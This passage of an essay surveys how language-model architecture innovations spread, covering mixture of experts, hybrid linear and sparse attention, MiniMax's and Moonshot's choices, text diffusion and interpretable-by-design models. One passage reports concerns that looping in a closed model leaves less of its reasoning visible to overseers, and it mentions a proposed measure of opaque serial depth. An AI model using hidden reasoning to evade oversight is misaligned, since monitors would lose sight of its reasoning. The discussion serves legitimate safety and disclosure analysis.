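Mixture of experts was a successful idea that took nearly five years to go from its modern form to a frontier model. Noam Shazeer and colleagues published that form in January 2017, placing layers of experts between the layers of a recurrent network. Google researchers then moved it into transformers. Their GShard translation model had 600 billion parameters in 2020, and Switch Transformer, which sent each token to a single expert, reached 1.6 trillion in January 2021. Google's GLaM, the first frontier use in the table, followed in December 2021 and outperformed GPT-3 on average across a set of language tasks.

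Outside Google, many developers kept building dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. That began to change in December 2023, almost seven years after Shazeer's paper, when the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Meta trained a dense model with 405 billion parameters in 2024, but in April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, one with 16 experts and one with 128. Both use 17 billion parameters per token. lambpetros treats Meta's switch as the clearest sign that the design had become established.

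In measurements that lambpetros collected from deployments and system papers, the saving typically amounted to two to three times the throughput of a dense model of similar quality, rather than the five to seven times vendors had claimed. With very long texts, the advantage shrank to between 1.3 and 1.5 times, because reading the KV cache took up more of the time.

By 2026, mixture of experts had replaced dense designs in large models. The late-November version of the *LLM Architecture Gallery* shows 93 models released in 2026, of which 71 use mixture of experts. The largest dense model among them has 33 billion parameters.

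### A census of open-weight models

The table shows how far developers have moved away from ordinary attention. It puts each of the same 93 models in one category, with a separate column for the 28 models with at least 500 billion parameters.

| How the model uses earlier text | All 93 models | 28 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mixed with linear, state space or convolution layers | 28 | 7 |
| Learned sparse attention, without such layers | 16 | 11 |
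| Sliding windows mixed with full attention | 30 | 7 |
| Compressed attention in every layer | 8 | 3 |
| Plain grouped-query attention in every layer | 11 | 0 |

How many models have "non-standard" attention depends on the baseline. The first two rows, the clearest departures, contain 44 of the 93 models, or 47 percent. Adding sliding windows and compressed attention raises the count to 82, or 88 percent. Compared with the 2017 transformer, all 93 are non-standard, because even the simplest share keys and values among heads.

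Eighteen of the 28 largest models fall in the first two rows of the table, compared with 26 of the other 65. The share of all models in those rows has also grown during the year, from 38 percent of those released up to the end of June to 56 percent of those released since. Three of the hybrids, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, also use learned sparse attention in their remaining attention layers.

These percentages describe a collection, and the collection has its own biases. Raschka picks models partly because their architectures are interesting. Several entries are also fine-tuned versions of other entries, so they repeat a design without anyone having chosen it again. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears three times in this way, counting K3.1 Pro and a version that the company Fireworks trained further. Four of the 28 models in the first row come from one company, Liquid AI, and combine attention with short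 convolutions. None has more than 8.3 billion parameters. (Liquid AI's founders helped invent liquid networks, but the company's models in the gallery are built from other parts.)

The residual stream has also changed in some models, which matters to interpretability researchers because many of their methods read from it. Eight of the 93 models use some version of hyper-connections and four use Attention Residuals. No frontier model in the table used either before April 2026.

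### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose

The census leaves out the strongest models because their developers don't publish the weights. OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023 as a transformer but withheld its size and other architectural details, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, which combine mixture of experts with grouped-query attention and sliding windows. OpenAI's best products at the time may have used a different architecture.

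Google has disclosed a little more about its main models. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described a mixture-of-experts transformer but didn't describe the attention layers in detail. Google has disclosed much more about its open-weight Gemma models, including that the largest Gemma 4 has 50 sliding-window layers and 10 that attend to the whole text.

Anthropic has published the least about layer design. The methods in its interpretability papers read the residual stream of Claude models and so assume a broadly transformer-like structure, which is indirect evidence of the design. As of late 2025, lambpetros found no public documentation of a pure state space frontier model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

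OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to date adoption in a closed model. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used an innovative technique that would leave less of its "thinking" visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. Despite this apparent confirmation, Raschka, writing after the launch, found nothing official, though he thought looping highly likely.

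Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Raschka points out, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. Astra doesn't count under the rule that excludes rumours about closed models, so the first documented frontier use of looping is GLM-5.4 that November. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106. If the reports about Astra are correct, the documented date is about two months late, a small error in a lag of more than eight years.

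Developers could publish a useful number about a model without publishing its whole design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to measure roughly how many steps of reasoning a model can carry out in sequence without writing any of them down. Redwood had already proposed that AI companies disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Publishing the number would reveal a large change in looping, but not most of the other changes in the table.

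### Lags in Barnett's catalogue

Barnett's list of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 includes only ideas that were adopted, but it can show how old the parts of a leading model are. The oldest, a technique for dividing work within a graphics chip, dates from February 2014, almost eleven years before DeepSeek-V3. Half of the 36 appeared in June 2022 or later.

Eight of the 36 are architectural. This table compares each one's age when Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 came out, using Barnett's publication dates.

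| Innovation | Published | Model | Age (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Jun 2017 | Llama 3 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Oct 2019 | Llama 3 | 57 |
| SwiGLU | Feb 2020 | Llama 3 | 53 |
| Rotary positions | Feb 2021 | Llama 3 | 41 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 3 | 14 |
| Higher base frequency for rotary positions | Sep 2023 | Llama 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 11 |
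| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 |

The date used here for rotary positions is two months earlier than the paper's, so their age differs from the one in the first table. The median age is 27.5 months. Ages in a finished model overstate adoption lags, because developers keep using a good part long after it first appears. For example, RMSNorm was 57 months old in Llama 3, but it had already reached Gopher at 26 months.

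Industry produced seven of the eight proposals, and a British university produced the other, RMSNorm. The compute used to develop these ideas has also risen steeply. Barnett estimates that the experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for the original transformer paper and 1.56 × 10²³ for multi-head latent attention, nearly 4,000 times as many. Both figures are lower bounds because they leave out unpublished failed experiments. The later figure also includes the training of a full-scale model.

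A university group could still develop a design that needs little compute. Barnett found that about half of all 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the initial paper often has to be followed by tests at scale, which can take far more compute. An academic group with an interpretable architecture would probably need a large company to pay for those tests.

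### The rule of 12, 24 and 36 months

In December 2025 lambpetros proposed that the work needed to integrate a change predicts how long the change takes to spread. Changes to the model's definition alone should take 12 to 18 months, changes that need new low-level GPU code 24 to 30 months, and changes to the systems that serve models to users 36 to 48 months. The evidence was one example of each: grouped-query attention, FlashAttention and mixture of experts.

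The FlashAttention case is well documented. The paper appeared in May 2022, the standard software library PyTorch included the second version in January 2024, and most new models relied on it by that May. The lag for mixture of experts is less clear because it depends on the starting paper. It is 36 months from Switch Transformer in January 2021 to around 2024, when many models adopted the design, but more than twice that if counted from Shazeer's 2017 paper.

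The rule concerns standard practice, whereas the thirty-row table records first frontier use, which has to come earlier. Grouped-query attention's two-month lag is therefore compatible with the rule, but the slow cases are not. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and multi-query attention only required a change to the model's definition, yet each took more than two years even to reach its first frontier model, and QK-Norm took four and a half years.

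The 2026 releases break the rule in the other direction by quickly adopting large-scale sparse attention, which the rule puts in the slowest class. DeepSeek published its version in September 2025, and Z.ai released GLM-5 with it five months later. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* confirms this from the published configuration files, which name DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the model class. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* adds that Z.ai was already using DeepSeek's training recipes, which would have made the method easier to adopt. Within 14 months of the first release, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and Mistral were using the method or a modified form.

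Kimi Delta Attention spread about as quickly, even though it needs both new GPU code and new serving software. Moonshot published it in October 2025, and by the end of August 2026 it was in the Ling series and in models from Moonshot, Z.ai and the Korean company Upstage. lambpetros had said the rule would be refuted if a change to GPU code became standard in under a year, or if a serving change spread within a single cycle of retraining. Kimi Delta Attention comes very close to meeting the second condition.

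One defence of the rule is that these designs were late members of older families. Linear attention as a whole took 55 months to reach a frontier model, mixture of experts took 59, and looping took 100. By the time Kimi Delta Attention appeared, engineers had spent years writing software for similar layers, and other developers could reuse much of it. That suggests a different rule, in which the first design of its kind takes four years or more and later variants take about one. GPT-3 is an exception, since it used fixed patterns of sparse attention in 2020, 13 months after OpenAI's own paper on them. But the new rule still fits the record since 2017 better than one based on integration effort alone.

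The essay's description of hybrids as niche is also out of date. Not counting Liquid AI's convolution models, 24 of the gallery's 93 models are hybrids, and the largest has 2.8 trillion parameters. The essay's more cautious claim has held up, since no pure state space model has appeared at the frontier.

Its forecast about the pace of change looks weaker. lambpetros argued that architecture was becoming a stable container and that most progress would come from training. The point about training may well still hold, but leading models gained new attention layers, new residual connections and looping in 2026 alone.

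### Candidates without an outcome

Eight proposals in the table are still open, and their absence from frontier models is weaker evidence against the newer ones. Titans is two years old and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are less than three, so neither has had as long as linear attention needed. Text diffusion is more than five years old. The Differential Transformer may be the closest to adoption, since its main idea works in Motif's 314-billion-parameter model. A small model from November 2026 also uses the idea, combined with the newer Mamba-3.

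Some newer proposals have no row yet, including Savant, which the start-up Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Savant uses sparse attention and accepts texts of 4 million tokens, about four times the limit of the largest frontier models. Subquadratic had launched in May with $29 million and an earlier model, SubQ, that accepted 12 million tokens. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, said the company had set Savant's initial limit lower to let customers get used to such long inputs.

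Savant's release doesn't count as a frontier adoption, because a long input limit doesn't show high general capability. It is also too early to call the release a failure, since the model was three days old on December 5. Sparse attention in general has already succeeded, but it is not yet known whether Subquadratic's version will reach a leading model.

Another candidate is Prefix Sliding, which Kahn describes as keeping the user's prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning while discarding much of what comes between. A third, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, feeds the final internal state for one token into the computation for the next. Raschka notes that its inventors tested it on a model with 1 billion parameters, where it shortened the written reasoning, but that the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. Both designs were months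 old in December 2026, so neither will have a two-year record, as every replacement in the table does, until 2028.

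## Why developers adopted, reversed or dropped a design

Several developers have publicly explained their design choices, and their most detailed explanations are about layers that keep a fixed-size state. Developers mix these layers with ordinary attention mainly because a fixed-size state is bad at exact recall.

### What a fixed-size state forgets

A linear attention head stores a key–value pair by multiplying the key by the value and adding the result to its state. Suppose keys have only two entries and each value is a single digit, so that the whole state is two numbers. A text gives Anna's digit as 2 and Ben's as 5. If Anna's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), the state is

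2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)

To look up Anna, the head takes the dot product of the state and her key, which gives exactly 2.

The text then gives Cara's digit as 7. In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both of the others, so Cara's key must overlap with theirs. If her key is (0.6, 0.8), adding 7 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (6.2, 10.6). Looking up Anna now gives 6.2 instead of 2, and looking up Ben gives 10.6 instead of 5. Ordinary attention would have kept three separate entries and could have put nearly all its weight on the right one.

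Newer layers make smaller errors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that a Kimi Delta Attention layer first retrieves what the state already holds for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. For Cara, the old state returns 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2, so the layer adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8). Cara's digit then comes back as exactly 7, Anna's as 3.08 and Ben's as 6.44. Some error remains because a two-dimensional state can't store three unrelated facts exactly.

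A head in Kimi K3 has a 128 × 128 matrix, so it can hold 128 keys at right angles to one another before any must overlap. A model has many such heads and can learn to store only what looks important. But it can't predict which phone number in a long document someone will ask about at the end.

### Mamba's route into hybrids

Gu and Dao proposed Mamba as a complete network in December 2023. Less than four months later, AI21 released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention with one attention layer in every eight. AI21 had compared three small models with 1.3 billion parameters each. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the transformer scored 84.1, pure Mamba 48.8 and the hybrid 90.9.

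Pure Mamba did poorly partly because it answered in the wrong format. When the prompt contained several labelled reviews as examples, the model sometimes answered "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of "Positive" or "Negative". AI21's researchers suspected that it lacked induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. They found such heads in the hybrid's few attention layers. Weak recall therefore makes it harder for a model to follow examples in its prompt, as well as to look up names and numbers. Waleffe and colleagues later found the same weakness in their 8-billion-parameter comparison.

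A few attention layers were enough to fix the problem. AI21 saw almost no difference between one attention layer in four and one in eight, so it chose one in eight, which needs less compute. At 256,000 tokens, Jamba's cache took 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) shows in theory how the two kinds of layer can split the work. In one of its proofs, a Mamba layer keeps track of how far back the relevant token is, and an attention layer then fetches that token.

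Tencent, IBM and NVIDIA later built larger hybrids with Mamba layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 has four. Tencent also used Mamba in a reasoning model, Hunyuan-T1, but *MiniMax-M1* (2025) notes that Tencent disclosed few details about the model.

While developing Jamba 1.5, AI21 also found that the original Mamba worked better than Mamba-2 when combined with attention, although Mamba-2 is stronger on its own. AI21's explanation was that Mamba-2's main advantage is its larger state, which matters less when attention layers can retrieve information from earlier in the text. The layer that tests best on its own may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who plans to combine it with attention.

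### MiniMax tries three kinds of attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax changed its attention design twice in about a year and a half. MiniMax-01, its 456-billion-parameter model of January 2025, had seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. MiniMax returned to full attention throughout with M2 in October 2025, then switched to sparse attention with M3 in June 2026.

The linear layer, Lightning Attention, suited models that write long chains of reasoning. MiniMax calculated that M1, a reasoning model it developed from MiniMax-01, needed about a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. Even so, M2 uses ordinary attention in all 62 layers. When users asked why, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that efficient attention "still has some way to go" in production systems.

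The most important reason was that MiniMax could not measure what it was losing by using the hybrid. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. It showed clear deficits only at larger scale, in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine facts from several places, such as finding a person's manager in one document and the manager's office in another. MiniMax built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses.

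M1's published results show how a benchmark could miss the problem. On a test of retrieving items from a 128,000-token conversation, the version of M1 with the longer reasoning limit scored 73.4, well above the 51.5 of DeepSeek's updated R1, which uses attention in every layer. One attention layer in eight may be enough for a single lookup but too few for a chain of lookups in which each depends on the last. This explanation would fit both results, though MiniMax doesn't offer it.

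Numerical precision was another reason. M1's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. One program generates the attempts and another adjusts the parameters, and both should give every token the same probability. In M1, their probabilities differed so much that rewards stopped rising. MiniMax's engineers traced the error to the output head, the final matrix that produces the probabilities. After they switched that matrix to 32-bit numbers, the probabilities nearly matched and rewards rose again.

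This problem is weak evidence against linear attention, since every language model has an output head. MiniMax hadn't seen it in smaller models with ordinary attention, but those models also had no experts. Another problem was more clearly caused by the linear layers. When the team lengthened the training texts too quickly, the gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) exploded. The team blamed Lightning Attention's decay rates, which differ between early and late layers.

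Sun's remaining complaint was about infrastructure. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the first Lightning Attention code as research software not yet fit for serving users. Even after MiniMax improved the code, linear attention remained sensitive to low-precision storage and hard to combine with two standard methods of reducing serving costs. These are prefix caching, which reuses work on earlier text, and speculative decoding, in which a faster component guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. When the main model rejects a guess, a server can delete the rejected tokens' entries from an ordinary cache, but a linear layer has already mixed those tokens into its state.

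Scholak's team had the same trouble. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) describes afternoons spent looking for a combination of software versions that didn't crash, and then finding that the serving program lacked prefix caching. The team was building hybrids and had good reason to want them to succeed.

### The ablations in the M2 report

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), published seven months after M2, reports measurements comparing full attention with a hybrid in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Its section on attention gives no scores for a linear hybrid, so readers have only MiniMax's word for the weaker multi-hop performance that led it to abandon Lightning Attention.

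| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a rare language with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
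| Customer service for a telecoms company, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The two designs performed almost equally on short texts. After fine-tuning, the hybrid scored higher on four of the twelve tests and tied on another. It did worse mainly on long texts, which coding agents produce all the time. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that the serving problems came from existing software and are not inherent to every efficient design.

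MiniMax made these hybrids by converting models that had already begun training with full attention. According to Sun, the attention heads that search the whole text form early in training, and later training can hardly shift their function to other parts of the model. The team tried to find those heads and leave them unchanged, but it couldn't identify them all. The result is therefore a fair test of conversion, but it is weak evidence about models that have sliding windows from the start.

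The phone maker Xiaomi soon reported the opposite result. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids could match or beat full attention if each head had a learned "sink", which lets the head give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had tried a related method, adding sink tokens, and Sun wrote that sinks were not the cause of MiniMax's trouble. It is still unclear whether the conversion, the exact kind of sink or the choice of tests explains the disagreement.

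### Sparse attention in M3

Tan and colleagues report that M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, describes the method. A small indexer scores all earlier tokens and groups them into blocks of 128. Each group of heads then attends to the 16 highest-scoring blocks (2,048 tokens), always including the current token's block.

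Choosing the best 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal can't pass back through it to improve the indexer. MiniMax instead trains the indexer to predict how the main attention distributes its weight among the chosen tokens. At the start of training, the indexer and the main attention both process the whole text, because an untrained indexer would pick blocks almost at random.

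The design still does some work on every earlier token. For a text of N tokens, the paper's formulas give these operations per token:

full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × N = 16,384N

sparse attention: 4 × 128 × N + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 = 512N + 67 million

The second line assumes the indexer's vectors have 128 entries. At about a million tokens the ratio is 28.4, which matches the reduction MiniMax reports. The indexer's scan makes up nearly nine-tenths of the remaining work, and the saving can't exceed 32-fold however long the text gets. The measured speed-ups are smaller: 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text.

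This time MiniMax published a comparison with full attention, using models with 109 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The model trained with sparse attention from the start scored higher than the full-attention model on 24 of 30 benchmarks. A second model, which switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens, scored higher than the full-attention model on 14, lower on 15 and the same on one. These results fit Sun's view that models adapt best to restricted attention when they train with it from early on.

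The converted model also matched full attention on long texts, scoring 72.12 on the RULER test suite at 128,000 tokens, against 72.00 for full attention. On RULER's variable-tracking task, which resembles multi-hop reasoning because it requires following a chain of assignments, it scored 96.8 against 97.8. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. M3 is also about four times as large as the test models, and MiniMax had seen losses from linear attention only at larger scale.

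MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3 instead of a better linear layer. Lai and colleagues say they kept softmax attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. The serving program vLLM supported M3 on launch day, and that work included prefix caching and speculative decoding, the two features that linear attention had made difficult. MiniMax had not given up on more efficient attention in 2025, and M3 adopted it within eight months of M2.

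### From Kimi Linear to K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, Moonshot put Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals into Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, after showing in controlled tests that each improved a 48-billion-parameter model. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Like Kimi Linear, K3 has no explicit position signal anywhere, which Raschka had not seen before in a frontier-level model.

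Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about a 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. This figure covers both new designs, a mixture-of-experts layer that uses 16 of 896 experts, and better training and data recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of linear attention.

Moonshot's earlier tests allow a rough estimate of the split. Attention Residuals gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.25. Scholak cites 1.16 for Kimi Linear, which is also best read as a saving in compute. The product of the two is 1.45, so the experts, the data and everything else would have to contribute another factor of 1.7. The new designs' combined gain is probably smaller than 1.45, because separate gains usually overlap. According to Raschka's account of Moonshot's report, Attention Residuals also adds about 4 percent overhead in training and 2 percent in running the model.

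K3 shows that a linear hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters. We can't tell from K3 how much multi-hop reasoning, if any, Moonshot gave up, because there is no full-attention Kimi of the same size to compare it with, and no developer would pay for one.

The linear layer has better outside evidence than the 2.5-fold figure. AliceAI's developers tested it against Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen models, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. They adopted it because it lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six points. However, they were choosing between two linear layers, not between linear and full attention.

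Moonshot also had to solve the serving problems that Sun had listed. It wrote prefix caching for its linear layers and contributed the code to vLLM. Prefix caching lets Moonshot reuse earlier work, and it charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can do so and $3.00 when it can't. In coding tasks it reuses more than 90 percent of the input, and at 90 percent the average price is $0.57. Without prefix caching, customers would pay about five times as much for input, so a new layer that prevented caching could easily cost more than it saved.

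AI did some of this engineering. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's GPU code optimisation.

K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The likely reason is efficiency, because those 24 layers accounted for most of the remaining processing on very long texts. The change reduces computation and memory traffic but not storage, since the server must still keep all the earlier tokens in case the model selects them when processing a later one.

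### Opposite conclusions within days

MiniMax (2025) published the English version of Sun's explanation on October 30, 2025. Within about a day, Moonshot released Kimi Linear and reported that its linear hybrid beat full attention. The two companies had tested different things, although they seemed to have reached opposite conclusions about the same idea.

Their linear layers weren't the same. Lightning Attention makes old content fade at a fixed rate in each head, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets out:

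Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here S is the state, v and k are the new value and key, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The layer cannot keep an important fact longer than a trivial one, and it adds every new value regardless of what the state already holds. Kimi Delta Attention avoids both problems by adjusting the fading to the current token and writing only corrections. Moonshot also used attention in one layer in four instead of one in eight.

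MiniMax's test was also larger. Its hybrid used 45.9 billion parameters for each token, compared with 3 billion for Moonshot's. Sun had just warned that good scores from a small model on standard benchmarks could mislead, and Moonshot's evidence was of that kind. The design was later used in K3, a model nearly sixty times as large, which partly answered the objection.

The companies also had different aims, since Moonshot was reporting a research result and MiniMax was releasing a product. Moonshot's flagship at the time, Kimi K2, still used full attention in every layer, and the company took another nine months to release a large model with linear-attention layers. In October 2025, neither company was selling a new flagship built on linear attention, so they disagreed much less about what to deploy than the headlines suggested.

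MiniMax's choice of full attention still required a lot of compute. M2 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its context grows quickly, and Scholak points out that this is where full attention needs the most compute. A training method called Delethink can limit the compute by teaching a model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens and discard most of each one. This reduces the pressure to change the architecture, but it works only within a single chain of reasoning, and M2 has to keep reasoning from earlier turns. MiniMax accepted the extra compute because it couldn't rule out hidden losses in the more efficient design. Developers would have the same doubts about a new architecture that saves no compute, and less reason to adopt it.

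### DeepSeek's constraint on hyper-connections

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, shows how a developer can make a promising but unstable design usable, in this case hyper-connections. These use a learned matrix at every layer to mix the residual streams, and the original version doesn't prevent the matrices from amplifying the signal. If each of V4's 61 layers amplified the signal by 10 percent, it would end up more than 300 times as large.

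To fix this, DeepSeek required every entry of the mixing matrix to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Multiplying two such matrices gives a matrix with the same properties, so the limit holds at any depth. In DeepSeek's own test on a 27-billion-parameter model, the constraint cut the worst amplification from about 3,000-fold to 1.6-fold, and the whole method added 6.7 percent to training time.

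This may also help explain why hyper-connections failed in Tencent's test at 3 billion parameters, although Tencent's simplified code could be the cause. Raschka notes that most of the new parts in K3 and V4 make a model cheaper to run, while the changes to the residual stream make it slightly better at a small extra cost. Developers will evidently accept a design that saves nothing if it consistently improves quality.

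### Text diffusion's speed and its price

Text diffusion has attracted capable developers since 2025 without reaching a frontier model. LLaDA, which researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group published in February 2025, is the clearest example of how it works. Training picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and asks the network to fill in all the gaps. The loss is

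L = −(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible text)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the total. When LLaDA writes an answer, it keeps only its most confident predictions in each round and tries the remaining gaps again.

With 8 billion parameters, LLaDA performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. It also beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem, but was much worse than GPT-4o at supplying the next one. A left-to-right model gets little training in working backwards, whereas LLaDA is trained to fill gaps in any order.

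The commercial attraction of diffusion models is speed. Inception, an American start-up, reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for the smaller version of Mercury Coder on a single H100, and Google reported 1,479 for its experimental Gemini Diffusion. A diffusion model can produce many tokens each time it reads its active parameters from memory, whereas a left-to-right model has to read them all again for each new token.

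But when a model predicts several tokens at once, it can't base any of them on the others. Suppose the next two words should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills both gaps independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Using more rounds avoids such mistakes but reduces the speed advantage. The advantage also shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because each reading of the parameters already serves all of them.

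Google has not said why it kept diffusion out of its main models, but its benchmark results suggest that quality was the obstacle. Gemini Diffusion nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, on the HumanEval coding test (89.6 percent against 90.2), but scored 16 points lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (40.4 percent against 56.5).

Diffusion language models have kept improving. In late 2025, Ant Group released LLaDA 2.0, a model with 100 billion parameters that it converted from a left-to-right model instead of training from scratch. Conversion makes diffusion much less risky for a large developer, which could try it on a model it already has. Inception released a diffusion reasoning model, Mercury 2, in February 2026. So far these models compete on speed and price, not on the highest capability.

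### What developers leave out

Outsiders learned of MiniMax's failed sliding-window experiment partly because the company had left the code in M2's public release, and people asked why the model didn't use it. Most abandoned experiments leave no such trace, so published explanations come disproportionately from developers announcing a success or defending a surprising choice.

Some secondhand accounts of these explanations also make the case against linear attention look better documented than it is. VentureBeat called MiniMax's results on linear and windowed attention "definitive", although MiniMax's report gives scores only for sliding windows. Scholak's otherwise careful essay says the failed conversion was to Lightning Attention, but Sun was writing about sliding windows.

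Even a developer with full access to the experiments may not know why a model turned out well. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) recounts a podcast interview in which Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, discussed this problem. An improvement that works in a small model may not help in a full-size one, and several that work separately may not work together. The largest training run is in effect a single experiment, and experts then have to judge which parts helped. MiniMax's and Moonshot's stated reasons are informed judgements of this kind. They are most convincing where a matched comparison supports them, as with M3's sparse attention.

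Shazeer left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from his start-up, Character.AI. The move suggests that OpenAI expects further gains from architecture and will pay for people who might find them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has found a successor to the transformer.

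## Designs that make models easier or harder to interpret

Developers chose nearly all the designs described so far to save money or improve quality. A few research groups have instead changed the architecture so that people can follow what the model computes. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the network they make readable, and the cost rises steeply as more of it becomes readable.

### Reading a network and decoding one

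Most interpretability research starts from an ordinary model that has already been trained. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a property of the text, such as whether it is about sport, from the model's internal vectors. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which researchers then try to name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random seeds also find different patterns in the same model. The underlying problem is that ordinary training rewards good predictions, whether or not the model computes in units that people recognise.

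In a network that is interpretable by design, the things people read are part of the computation. Madsen's team, at the start-up Guide Labs, sets five conditions:

- The variables in the explanation must help produce the output.
- The explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes one of them.
- Training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind.
- The label on each variable must describe it accurately.
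- The variables must together account for a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported openly.

A model can meet these conditions for one kind of question and remain opaque in every other respect, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge.

Some researchers doubt that ordinary networks are as hard to read as the case for interpretable designs assumes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped establish the view that networks are tangled black boxes, now thinks most neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. If Cammarata is right, developers have less reason to adopt an architecture designed for interpretability.

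### Concept layers and Steerling-8B

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model for classification. To identify a bird, the model first estimates properties that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Its training examples must be labelled with the properties as well as the species. If the last step is a weighted sum, people can see which properties decided the prediction.

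Nobody can list every concept that a text might involve, so this approach doesn't transfer directly to language. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a second set of concepts, without labels, to represent whatever the labelled ones miss. Guide Labs used the same idea in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released by late February 2026.

Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer block and the output matrix. It splits the final vector h into three parts and passes on their sum:

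h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

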